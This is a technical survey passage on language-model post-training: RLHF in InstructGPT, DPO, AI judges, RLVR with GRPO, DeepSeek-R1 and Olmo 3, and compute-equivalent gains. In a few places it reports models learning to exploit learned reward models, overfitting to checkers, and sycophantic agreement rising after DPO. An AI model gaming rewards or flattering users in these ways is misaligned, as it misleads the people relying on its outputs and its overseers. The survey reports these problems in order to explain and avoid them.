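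During the third stage, the team also kept training on some of GPT-3's original pretraining text, because RLHF alone had lowered scores on several standard tests.

Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons. To give GPT-3 a better chance, two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for a prefix that would make it follow instructions. With the best prefix, GPT-3 still lost 71% of the time. The fairest test of preference learning itself is against a 175-billion-weight GPT-3 fine-tuned only on demonstrations, which InstructGPT beat 73% of the time. Labellers who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences. On tasks such as summarising, where the output should contain only information from the input, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

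This training took little computation compared with pretraining. Fine-tuning the largest model on demonstrations used 4.9 petaflop/s-days, and the reinforcement learning used 60. (A petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a quadrillion operations per second.) Together, the two stages used less than 2% of the 3,640 petaflop/s-days it took to pretrain GPT-3.

In the most famous result, labellers preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-weight InstructGPT to those from plain GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights. This is probably mainly because GPT-3 often didn't attempt the task, as with the "(2 points)" answer, so a small model that made even a mediocre attempt was more useful. For example, when asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced a list of further writing prompts.

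So the comparison shows how much of a large model's ability can go unused, but it is much weaker evidence about knowledge. About 57% of the customers' prompts were for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% were for classification or question answering, so factual knowledge may often have had little influence on the ratings. The test prompts also came from users of earlier InstructGPT models, which probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but the results changed little with prompts written for GPT-3.

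Standard tests show the difference in ability. The models scored below had worked examples in their prompts, which made them less likely to fail by misunderstanding the format.

| Test | GPT-3, 1.3 billion | InstructGPT, 1.3 billion | GPT-3, 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (common sense, % correct) | 55.0 | 55.9 | 79.1 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic, F1) | 25.4 | 23.9 | 35.3 |
| SQuAD v2 (reading comprehension, F1) | 58.9 | 58.3 | 69.8 |
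| French to English (BLEU) | 31.4 | 27.7 | 39.9 |

On all four tests, the small InstructGPT scored far below the large GPT-3. It was within two points of the small GPT-3 on three of them and worse at translation. So post-training made labellers prefer the small model's answers to the large model's without giving it the large model's abilities. Gudibande and colleagues later found a similar gap between ratings and knowledge in models that imitated ChatGPT.

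### Learning from preferences without a reward model

RLHF is cumbersome, because developers have to train several models and generate new responses throughout. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses the formula for the optimum in reverse. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the two models:

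$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

In the three-answer example with $\beta = 0.5$, the first term is 1.415 for the excellent answer and −0.585 for the poor one. The difference of 2 equals the gap between their rewards. Each value is below the true reward by $\beta \log Z = 0.585$.

Computing $Z$ is impractical because it is a sum over all possible responses. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so $Z$ cancels out. Putting this expression for the reward into the reward model's loss, with the model in training, $p_\theta$, in place of $p^*$, gives the DPO loss:

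$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

This is ordinary supervised training on pairs. At the start, the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one, the loss at $\beta = 0.5$ falls to 0.41. Each update gives more weight to pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the model degenerate. The loss depends only on the difference between the two terms, so it can fall even when the preferred response becomes less likely, if the probability of the rejected one falls by a larger factor.

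In the Reddit experiment, GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries above human-written ones about 61% of the time, and PPO's about 57% of the time. Human raters who compared the two methods directly chose DPO in 58% of cases. These models had at most 6 billion weights, so the results don't show how well DPO would work on larger ones.

On dialogue, DPO performed about as well as or better than best-of-128, in which a program samples 128 responses from the fine-tuned model and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. Best-of-128 doesn't change the model's weights, so the model could already produce the responses it finds, and most of DPO's gain may come from making such responses the normal output. According to *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), choosing among samples at the time of use has the advantage of keeping the model broadly capable, whereas training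 builds one particular reward into it. But running a model 128 times for every request takes far too much computation for most purposes.

DPO and RLHF have the same optimum in theory but can lead to different models in practice. DPO uses a fixed set of responses, often written by another model, and never evaluates what the model being trained would currently produce. Chang and colleagues chose reinforcement learning over DPO so that the reward would apply to the model's current responses.

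### Judgments by AI models

Human judgments are expensive to collect, so many developers now have a language model judge responses instead. In the method Rafailov and colleagues describe, people write a rubric, and a model applies it to each pair of responses. Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) is a well-known early example, designed to make a model harmless.

AI judges can agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. In the comparison between DPO and PPO summaries, GPT-4 agreed with a human rater 67% of the time, and two human raters agreed 65% of the time. But an AI judge's choices depend on how its instructions are worded. When told only to pick the better summary, GPT-4 favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, and DPO won only 47% of comparisons, against 58% with human judges. Adding a request for conciseness raised DPO's win rate with GPT-4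 to 54%.

Some AI judges write out their reasons before giving a verdict. *RRC* (2026) calls these generative reward models, while discriminative ones output only a score. A common way to turn a written verdict into a number for reinforcement learning is to use the probability that the judge gives to the token naming the winner. *RRC* uses this method as its main baseline.

If the judge is a stronger model, part of what the student learns comes from the judge's own training, as in distillation. According to *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), open recipes have relied heavily on models such as GPT-4o to produce preference data with high-quality preferred responses. To test whether this is necessary, its researchers trained an 8-billion-weight model on responses written and judged only by models with at most 3 billion weights, and lost little performance. Copying can't easily explain this,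 since even the preferred responses came from weaker models. The paper proposes that a clear difference in quality between two responses shows the model which way to improve, even if neither is very good.

*Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of fully open models, applies this idea to reasoning. Training the model to imitate certain responses no longer improved it, so its developers paired those responses with worse ones and trained on the contrast with DPO. They treat preference learning as a way to raise capability beyond what instruction tuning can achieve, and also to fit a model to people's tastes.

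### What recent open recipes use

Two well-documented open recipes, Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, use instruction tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) breaks down Olmo 3's DPO data. It consists of 125,000 pairs built to have a clear quality gap, 125,000 pairs that GPT-4.1 helped to select, and 10,000 pairs from longer conversations. (The paper also found that the 7-billion-weight model's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO.)

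Other developers have moved away from pairs of responses. *Bathys* (2026), a recipe for models that search the web, uses instruction tuning, then KTO, then reinforcement learning. KTO learns from single responses labelled as good or bad, and it gave better results than DPO from the same pool of data. But the two methods used the data in different forms, so the comparison doesn't show that KTO's objective is better in itself.

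Chang and colleagues use RLHF only as the last of eight stages, without any new human judgments. The reward comes from an open reward model with 8 billion weights. They put this stage last to limit how long the model trained on a learned reward, which is the easiest kind to exploit. Finding suitable prompts took several attempts. The reward model couldn't reliably score complex instructions, and with one varied set of prompts the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning got worse. They finally used 75,815 prompts from an older public dataset and lowered the scores of overlong responses. On Arena-Hard, a test in which a judge compares a model's answers with those of a baseline, the win rate rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. The other benchmarks they tracked during the run moved by at most 1.3 points.

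DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trains a separate expert for each domain, such as mathematics or coding. Each expert goes through instruction tuning and then reinforcement learning with reward models tailored to its domain, and DeepSeek finally distills the experts into one model (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026).

Learned rewards now have a smaller role than they did in InstructGPT. *G3PO* (Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift towards automatic checks in areas such as mathematics, where correctness is clear and models had learned to exploit reward models. Preferences remain useful where no check exists, and they can also separate answers that get the same result from a check. G3PO ranks a model's responses to each question by correctness first, then uses a learned score only to order responses within the correct and incorrect groups. On four sets of medical questions, a 7-billion-weight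 model trained this way averaged 65.2%, compared with 62.7% for the same model trained on correctness and format alone.

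## What do automatically checked answers add?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) takes its reward from a checker, such as a program that matches final numbers or runs code, instead of from a reward model.

### From eight attempts to one update

Each round of training has four steps:

1. The program takes a question and samples a group of solutions from the current model, often 8 or 16.
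2. A checker gives each solution a reward, usually 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The program compares each reward with the average of the group.
4. It adjusts the weights so that solutions with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.

Most developers do this with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For a group of $G$ solutions with rewards $r_1, \ldots, r_G$, GRPO gives solution $i$ the advantage

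$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

If two solutions in a group of eight are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75}$, or about 0.433. Each correct solution gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. The table shows the advantages for other groups of eight, with and without dividing by the standard deviation.

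| Correct solutions out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | Without the division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +0.88 / −0.13 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | +0.75 / −0.25 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.50 / −0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | +0.13 / −0.88 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

A group with no correct solution gives no training signal, because every reward equals the mean and so every advantage is zero. This happens often on hard questions. If a model solves a question in 2% of attempts, about 85% of its groups of eight attempts contain no correct solution. RLVR therefore needs a model that already succeeds sometimes, which is one reason researchers disagree about whether it can create new abilities.

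*Olmo 3*, from the Allen Institute for AI, discards groups in which all rewards are equal and keeps sampling other questions until the batch is full. It also leaves out the division by the standard deviation, because that division gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the model. The absolute values of the advantages in a group with one correct solution add up to about two-thirds of the total for a group with four correct solutions when the division is used, and to less than half when it is left out.

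The checker usually tests only the final answer, and GRPO applies the same advantage to every token of a solution. A solution with a correct final answer therefore gets the full reward even if some of its steps are wrong, and so does a lucky guess. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a group of eight random guesses contains two correct answers on average. When it contains exactly two, each gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as if both had come from sound solutions.

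GRPO then maximises

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta\, \text{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\rho_i$ is the probability of solution $i$ under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. The clip function limits how far one sample can move the model. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a correct solution stops contributing once it has become 20% more likely, and a wrong one once it has become 20% less likely.

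PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, has the same kind of limit. It also trains a second network, often as large as the model, to predict the final reward from an unfinished response. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, point out that this prediction is very hard for long solutions, because the model may later revise what it wrote. When they compared the algorithms on maths problems, PPO with a common default setting did considerably worse than GRPO, but after tuning it did almost as well. GRPO's main advantage is probably that it takes less compute and is easier to use.

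The KL penalty matters less here than in RLHF, because a program that checks answers by matching numbers works equally well however far the model has moved from its starting point. Guo and colleagues set $\beta$ to only 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model every 400 steps. *Olmo 3* uses no KL penalty and reports that training stayed stable without one.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

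DeepSeek-R1-Zero was the first well-documented use of RLVR on a large base model without any instruction tuning. Guo and colleagues started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion weights, 37 billion of them active for each token, and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. They used a short template to instruct the model to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. They gave one reward for a correct answer and another for using the tags. They avoided learned reward models for reasoning because models had learned to exploit them in large-scale training.

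The training questions came from four areas:

- 26,000 maths problems, from school exams to international olympiads, but no proofs, because proofs are hard to check automatically;
- 17,000 programming-competition problems, along with 8,000 bugs from real software projects;
- 22,000 multiple-choice science questions with four to eight options;
- 15,000 logic puzzles.

At each step the program sampled 16 solutions to each of 32 questions, so over 10,400 steps the model wrote about 5.3 million solutions. (Guo and colleagues describe this as 1.6 passes over the data, which would imply about 208,000 questions, more than twice as many as they list.)

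On AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, the share of problems solved in one attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer among 16 attempts raised the share solved to 86.7%. Nature Asia reports the same single-attempt score for the version of the paper published in *Nature* in 2025. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so lucky guesses can't explain the rise.

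The starting score may make the gain look larger than it was. *Olmo 3* reports that reinforcement learning on the Olmo base model worked much better with simple prompts than with templates that use reasoning tags, so the template may also have held back DeepSeek's base model. The paper also warns that if test questions have leaked into earlier training data, even meaningless rewards can raise scores as much as correct ones. Outsiders can't rule this out for R1-Zero because DeepSeek has not published the pretraining text.

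That text probably helped in legitimate ways too. According to Guo and colleagues, it contained a lot of mathematics and code, and some of its web pages included answers written by OpenAI's models. They think this is why the base model could produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. *Olmo 3* provides evidence for the same idea from an experiment that ran RLVR on two early base models. The one with too little reasoning text in mid-training did not learn to check its answers or go back and try another approach.

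R1-Zero's responses grew steadily longer during training, although no reward depended on length. If solutions that include a check or a second approach are correct more often, training makes these longer solutions more common. At one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more common in passages where the model reconsidered a step. When the team raised the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens after 8,200 steps, both accuracy and response length jumped. The algorithm can also cause some of the growth in length. If it averages the loss within each response first, a long wrong answer gets a smaller penalty per token than a short one. *Olmo 3* avoids this bias by averaging over all the tokens in a batch.

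R1-Zero was not a good assistant. It mixed Chinese and English in its reasoning and scored only 46.6% on IF-Eval, a test of following exact instructions. To make the finished product, DeepSeek-R1, the team went back to the base model and fine-tuned it on a few thousand of R1-Zero's correct solutions, rewritten to be easier to read. They then applied reinforcement learning, a second round of instruction tuning on broader data, and more reinforcement learning. They used learned preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use led the model to exploit them.

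R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, just 1.9 points above R1-Zero. But it scored 83.3% on IF-Eval and 92.3% on Arena-Hard, where R1-Zero scored 53.6%. Training on checked answers was enough for nearly all of the maths performance, but following instructions and writing well required other training.

### Olmo 3, stage by stage

R1-Zero shows what RLVR can do for a base model, but most developers apply RLVR after instruction tuning and preference learning, when it has less to add. *Olmo 3* gives scores after each of these stages, along with the data and code. The table shows results for its 32-billion-weight reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think. The last two columns come from the same reinforcement learning run, after 750 and 2,300 steps.

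| Test | Instruction tuning | DPO | RL, 750 steps | RL, 2,300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 70.5 | 74.5 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFBench (exact instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |
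| AlpacaEval (chat, judged by a model) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

The largest gain was on IFBench, which tests whether a response meets conditions that a program can check. About 29% of the 104,869 training prompts taught this kind of task, so the gain is real but close to what the model practised. Factual recall fell, which is not surprising, since practice on maths and code adds no facts. The chat score lost everything it had gained from DPO, even though a fifth of the prompts were general chat, for which the reward came from a language model acting as judge. (Strictly speaking, then, this stage is only mostly RLVR.)

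Olmo 3's maths gain looks small next to R1-Zero's, but Olmo 3 had already learned from 2.25 million examples, most of them with long reasoning written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Those models had been trained with reinforcement learning, so Olmo 3 had already received much of the benefit by imitating them.

Olmo 3.1 Instruct, a version of the same size that answers without a separate reasoning passage, scored 8.2% on AIME 2025 after instruction tuning, 23.3% after DPO and 57.9% after RLVR. Its developers had built it from the instruction-tuned Think model, which scored 66.2%, and then trained it on short answers. Much of the later gain may therefore be the return of an ability that the short answers had hidden, rather than new mathematical skill.

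Preference learning and RLVR seem to help in different ways. On the 7-billion-weight model, the average over ten benchmarks was 70.1% after instruction tuning alone, 72.7% with DPO added, 71.9% with 1,000 steps of RLVR added, and 74.1% with both. The combined gain of 4.0 points is close to the 4.4-point sum of the separate gains, though each figure comes from a single run.

Mixing different kinds of questions also helped. When the team trained a model only on exact instructions, its scores on those tasks rose but its chat score fell. A model trained on a mixture did about as well on exact instructions and kept its chat score. Models trained on one type of task earned higher rewards during training without doing better on the tests, which suggests that some of those rewards came from overfitting to the checker.

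### Training models to use tools

*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer et al., 2026) defines an agent as a language model plus a "harness", the surrounding code that calls tools and passes the results back to the model. RLVR suits agents in principle, because a program can often check whether a task succeeded, but the training has to include such tasks. Olmo 3.1 Instruct's reinforcement learning data had no tool-use category, and its score on a function-calling test barely changed, from 58.6% to 58.8%.

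Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolution Reasoner*, trained small models to plan tool calls from a user's request and a description of the available tools. With GRPO, Qwen3-8B reached 60.9% after one hour of training and 67.6% after ten. Their own method addresses the problem of groups with no correct answer:

1. The model attempts the task without help.
2. A slowly updated copy of the model sees the correct answer and writes reasoning that leads to it. The program keeps only reasoning that arrives at the right answer.
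3. With this reasoning in its context, the copy predicts each next token of the unaided attempt.
4. Training moves the model's own predictions towards the copy's.

The model thus gets a signal for every token, even when all its unaided attempts fail. On tool use, this method reached 64.6% after one hour but only 68.2% after ten, barely ahead of GRPO. On chemistry questions, its lead after ten hours was larger, 82.9% against 73.9%. These are each model's best test scores within the time limit, so they somewhat overstate how well all the methods perform. Reasoning written with the answer in view may also justify the answer without being a way to find it.

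These tasks are much simpler than real agent work, where a model may act for hours before anyone can check the result. Slow checks were already a problem for DeepSeek-R1. Guo and colleagues did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each evaluation took so long, and R1 was not much better at software engineering tasks than DeepSeek's ordinary chat model. The order of stages in Bathys helps with such hard tasks because the model is already somewhat competent at web search before it has to learn from its own attempts.

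### What more reinforcement learning compute buys

Olmo 3 Think's longer run is a useful test of extra training because only the amount of training changed. After releasing the first version, the developers continued training for another 21 days on 224 chips, making more passes over the same prompts. The model's score rose by a further 5.6 points on AIME 2025 and 20.5 on IFBench, while programming stayed flat and chat got worse. *Olmo 3* reports that performance had not fully levelled off when the team ran out of computing power.

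Two points on a curve can't establish a scaling law, and the tests followed different patterns. On OMEGA, another maths test, the first 750 steps brought 5.4 points and the next 1,550 only 2.8. On AIME 2025, the same two stretches brought 1.8 and 5.6 points. When the team instead applied RLVR directly to the 7-billion-weight base model, maths scores rose quickly in the first couple of hundred steps and slowly after that. Gains can also come late, as in the experiments by Shi and colleagues, where GRPO left Qwen3-8B's biology score at 30.5% after one hour and had raised it to 68.1% after ten.

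The extension of the Olmo run took about 113,000 chip-hours, or 11% of the roughly 1.04 million that went into pretraining, including mid-training. The share for InstructGPT was under 2%. (Chip-hours overstate the share of actual computation, because chips work less efficiently when they generate text one token at a time.)

Most of this effort goes into writing solutions. In a typical Olmo run, a step took 1,000 seconds, of which updating the weights took only 125. The 32-billion-weight model needed about five times as much computing power for generation as for training, and the 7-billion-weight model about 14 times as much. Better text-generation software therefore helped a great deal, and the team made its reinforcement learning four times faster overall.

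### Paying for longer responses

Longer responses also require more computation after training. Instruction tuning on short answers takes extra computation only once, and the finished model needs no more per response than before. When a model scores higher because it writes 15,000 tokens instead of 600, users pay and wait for the extra tokens with every request.

Olmo 3 Think's responses during reinforcement learning averaged 14,628 tokens. As a rule of thumb, training on a token takes about three times as much computation as generating one, so pretraining on 5.5 trillion tokens took about as much computation as generating 16.5 trillion. If each response is 14,000 tokens longer than a direct answer, the extra tokens in about 1.2 billion responses take as much computation as all of pretraining. A popular service could generate that many responses quickly, although everyday requests need less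 reasoning than these training problems.

Long responses can come from reinforcement learning or from earlier training. R1-Zero's responses grew longer during RLVR, whereas Olmo 3 Think had already learned to write long responses from its instruction data, and their length dipped slightly during RLVR before rising slowly. Comparing either model with one that answers briefly mixes the effect of using each token better with the effect of using more tokens. Comparing scores at an equal number of tokens would separate the two.

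Some of the length is unnecessary. Guo and colleagues found that R1 used fewer tokens on simple problems than on hard ones but still reasoned too much about some simple questions. Olmo 3 Instruct's developers removed chat examples from the DPO data when the preferred response was much longer than the rejected one. This shortened answers and initially lowered maths scores. After reinforcement learning, however, the model that started with shorter answers performed better than the one that started with longer answers. The team suspects that it made better use of the 8,000 tokens allowed for each response.

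## How large are the gains, compared with more pretraining?

Ten-point rises on a maths test and a reading test may be improvements of very different sizes, and neither shows whether more pretraining would have done as well. Researchers therefore convert gains into training compute. A technique's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to produce the same improvement without it. If a fine-tuned model matches an untuned one that took five times as much compute to train, the gain is 5.

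### A worked case

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, applied this measure to published results for more than a dozen techniques. The calculation has four steps:

1. Measure the score of a model trained with compute $C$, without the technique.
2. Measure the score of the same model with the technique.
3. Estimate the compute $C'$ that a model without the technique would need to reach the second score.
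4. Divide $C'$ by $C$.

In a 2022 experiment, language models wrote coding puzzles and solutions, a Python interpreter checked the solutions, and the researchers fine-tuned models on the correct ones. The models ranged from 125 million to 2.7 billion weights and were all pretrained on the same text. Training compute is roughly six operations per weight per token, so the largest model took $2.7 \times 10^9 / 1.25 \times 10^8$, or about 22, times as much compute as the smallest. After fine-tuning, the smallest model outperformed the largest untuned one, so the gain was equivalent to more than a roughly 22-fold increase in training compute. The fine-tuning data was about 100 million tokens, or 0.04% of the pretraining text.

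The figure is only a lower bound, because there was no larger untuned model to compare with. It also depends on the number of attempts, since the scores are pass@100 and Davidson and colleagues note that the gain is much bigger at pass@10. One would expect this if fine-tuning mostly made occasional successes more frequent.

### The 2023 estimates

Most of the techniques in the survey had a gain above 5, and some above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as pretraining. But the survey covers everything developers can do to a model after pretraining, and much of that isn't training, so the table separates the techniques that involve training from those that don't.

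| Technique | Changes the model's weights? | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost (share of pretraining) | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on checked, model-written coding puzzles | Yes | Over 22 (coding) | 0.04% | Unchanged |
| Learning to use a web browser | Yes | Over 13 (answering questions) | 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Imitating a stronger model | Yes | About 10 | 2.5% | Unchanged |
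| Further training on cleaned scientific papers | Yes | About 5 (science), over 67 (maths) | 10% | Unchanged |
| Worked examples in the prompt | No | Over 26 on one benchmark, less on others | None | 5 to 50 times |
| Prompting for step-by-step reasoning | No | Over 9 | None | 10 times |
| Agent program that searches over solutions | No | Over 10 (coding) | None | About 80 times |
| Picking the best of 100 solutions with a trained verifier | No, but trains a separate verifier | Over 26 (maths) | 0.05% | 200 times |

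Some of the fine-tuning gains also depend on new information. The scientific papers added 118 gigabytes of text, a browser brings in web pages while the model is being used, and the imitating model learned from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The coding puzzles come closest to getting more out of the same pretraining data.

These estimates are dated, because they come mostly from models of the GPT-3 generation and predate reasoning models, which write out long solutions before they answer. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, from August 2025, extended the method to reasoning models. It fitted a curve of score against pretraining compute for OpenAI's GPT models and used it to estimate how much compute a GPT model would have needed to match o1, the first reasoning model. On a set of hard science questions, the estimate was about nine times the compute of GPT-4o, o1's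 likely predecessor. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet compared with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times the compute, with a central value of about 10.

Only about half of that gain came from training, and the rest came from letting the model reason for longer when answering. The two effects multiply, so each would be worth a factor of about 3. The estimate for training may still be too high, because even with extended reasoning switched off, Claude 3.7 wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor. Epoch AI also had to assume that both Claude versions shared a base model, which Anthropic has not explicitly stated.

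### Why the multiples are fragile

The conversion exaggerates small differences. If a benchmark score rises by $s$ points for every tenfold increase in compute, a technique that adds $g$ points has a compute-equivalent gain of

$$10^{g/s}$$

In one comparison of agent programs, Davidson and colleagues took $s$ to be 15 points, based on just two models. With $g$ at 39, that gives a gain of about 400. The gain would have been 89 if $s$ were 20, and almost 8,000 if $s$ were 10. On a test where more pretraining barely helps, $s$ is close to zero and even a trivial improvement looks enormous. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that researchers tend to publish comparisons that favor their own method.

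The highest figure in their summary table is a gain of more than 3,900 for InstructGPT over plain GPT-3, measured by labellers' preferences. They got it by multiplying a factor of 30 for instruction tuning by 130 for RLHF. They call this overly optimistic, because the training optimised for exactly those preferences, and they found no gain on many standard language tests. A gain of 3,900 on one measure is clearly worth less than 3,900 times the pretraining, which would improve the model at nearly everything.

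There may also be too little text for the equivalent pretraining run. When developers divide compute efficiently between model size and text, a hundredfold increase in compute means about ten times as much text. For a model pretrained on 30 trillion tokens, that is 300 trillion, which equals Epoch AI's central estimate for all public human-written text. Epoch concedes that the larger gains correspond to runs that nobody could carry out with existing data. The multiple is then still a rough guide to how much post-training achieved, but it no longer describes a choice between two ways to spend money.

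### Evidence from thousands of models

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead asked how good models get after post-training, for a given amount of pretraining. They used about 7,000 model checkpoints from 2022 to 2026 and six benchmarks. For each benchmark, they estimated the score that 98% of post-trained models with a given pretraining compute do not exceed. They chose this level over the single best score because the best score is often a fluke and rises just because more people try. This 98% limit follows an S-shaped curve as compute grows. The table gives its value at $10^{24}$ operations.

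| Benchmark | Estimated limit (%) | Gain from post-training |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (exact instructions) | 82.8 | Large |
| MATH Level 5 (competition maths) | 53.9 | Large |
| BBH (mixed reasoning) | 70.0 | Much smaller |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 56.3 | Much smaller |
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 53.5 | Much smaller |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.4 | Much smaller |

Base models already score close to the limit on MMLU-Pro, which mainly tests knowledge, but far below it on competition maths and following exact instructions.

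The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) gives a similar result. On the multiple-choice parts of a range of exams, GPT-4 averaged 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after it. These questions mostly require knowledge, and their answer format is simple enough for a base model to follow, so the result is good evidence that RLHF added almost nothing to what GPT-4 could recall. It is much weaker evidence about long calculations or tasks with many instructions, where Zhang and colleagues found the large gains.

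The limits were stable over time on four of the six benchmarks, where a curve fitted to older models came within two percentage points of its intended coverage on the next generation. Maths was the main exception. According to a second model that Zhang and colleagues fitted, the limit for models with 13 billion weights rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro between the start and end of their data. The 53.9% in the table pools different periods, so it is out of date for maths. Larger models kept their advantage on knowledge tests.

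The study can't show how much of this progress was made with the same pretraining data. It sorts models by the pretraining compute of their base, so a small model trained on a much larger model's solutions counts as a low-compute model. Newer base models are also trained on better text, which often includes worked solutions. To isolate the effect of post-training, researchers need to use the same base model throughout.

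### Comparisons with a fixed base

*Olmo 3* gives scores for both the 32-billion-weight base model and the reasoning model built from it. Scores rose from 43.8% to 96.2% on MATH, from 77.6% to 88.6% on BBH, and from about 77% (averaging the four subject groups) to 86.4% on MMLU. Errors fell by more than nine-tenths on MATH and by about four-tenths on MMLU. The developers used different test suites for the two models, and the finished one could reason at length before answering, so these gains do not reflect training alone. The pattern still matches the one Zhang and colleagues found.

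A more famous example is OLMoE, an earlier model from the same institute. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, a newsletter article, reports that the model's average on its post-training tests rose from 35 to 48 between two versions "without touching the majority of pretraining". Some of the 13 points may come from new text, because that wording allows for changes to the rest of pretraining and the article counts mid-training as part of post-training. The same caution applies to the article's quotation from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said that most of the improvement in Claude 3.6 and 3.7 came from post-training but gave no figures.

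The extended reinforcement learning run that produced Olmo 3.1 Think is a cleaner case. Ai2 (the Allen Institute for AI) confirms that it resumed the previous version's run on the same training set, so the base model, instruction data and preference data did not change. But the gains from the extra steps reflect only the last part of post-training, on a model that was already good at maths.

The starting model seems to determine which problems post-training can fix, more than the difficulty of the problem or the details of the recipe. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) tested 18 post-training runs from two starting models with 1.5 billion weights, on up to 1,532 competition maths problems. Independent runs from the same starting model largely improved the same rarely solved problems, but the correlation between gains from the two different starting models was only 0.25. The problems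 that will improve are hard to identify in advance. The starting model's success rate, the probability it assigned to a correct solution and a larger model's success rate together explained at most 30% of the predictable variation.

### Olmo 3.1 and Grok 4

Stanford HAI's AI Index reports that Olmo 3.1 Think, which has 32 billion weights, performs comparably on several benchmarks to xAI's Grok 4, which has an estimated 3 trillion. The AI Index attributes this to "pruning, deduplication, and curation alone".

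In the Index's own chart, Olmo scores 78.1% on AIME 2025 and Grok 4 scores 92.7%, so Olmo got three times as many answers wrong. The scores come from different testers, and the models differ in pretraining text, size and post-training, so the comparison can't isolate any one cause.

Olmo's gains did not come from reinforcement learning alone, because before that final stage the model had trained on millions of examples, most with reasoning by stronger models, and on preference pairs. A better comparison is with OLMo 2, its predecessor of the same size. Between the two generations, the base model's MATH score rose from 31.0% to 43.8%, while the finished model's rose from 49.2% to 96.2%. Better pretraining and mid-training data probably helped the later stages more than the base scores suggest. But if data curation explained the whole improvement, most of it should already have been visible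 in the base model.

### What post-training costs now

InstructGPT's post-training took less than 2% of the compute of its pretraining, which was normal for the time. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models before late 2024 used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Reasoning techniques then made it worthwhile to spend far more on post-training. Epoch AI illustrates this with a model that has $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. With the new techniques, the same $2 million of post-training could bring a model with $20 million of pretraining to the same overall performance.

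Epoch AI cites an estimate that compute for reasoning training is growing tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pretraining compute, it would match pretraining in eight months, and any further growth would have to come out of the whole compute budget. Epoch AI expected this pace to last little more than a year.

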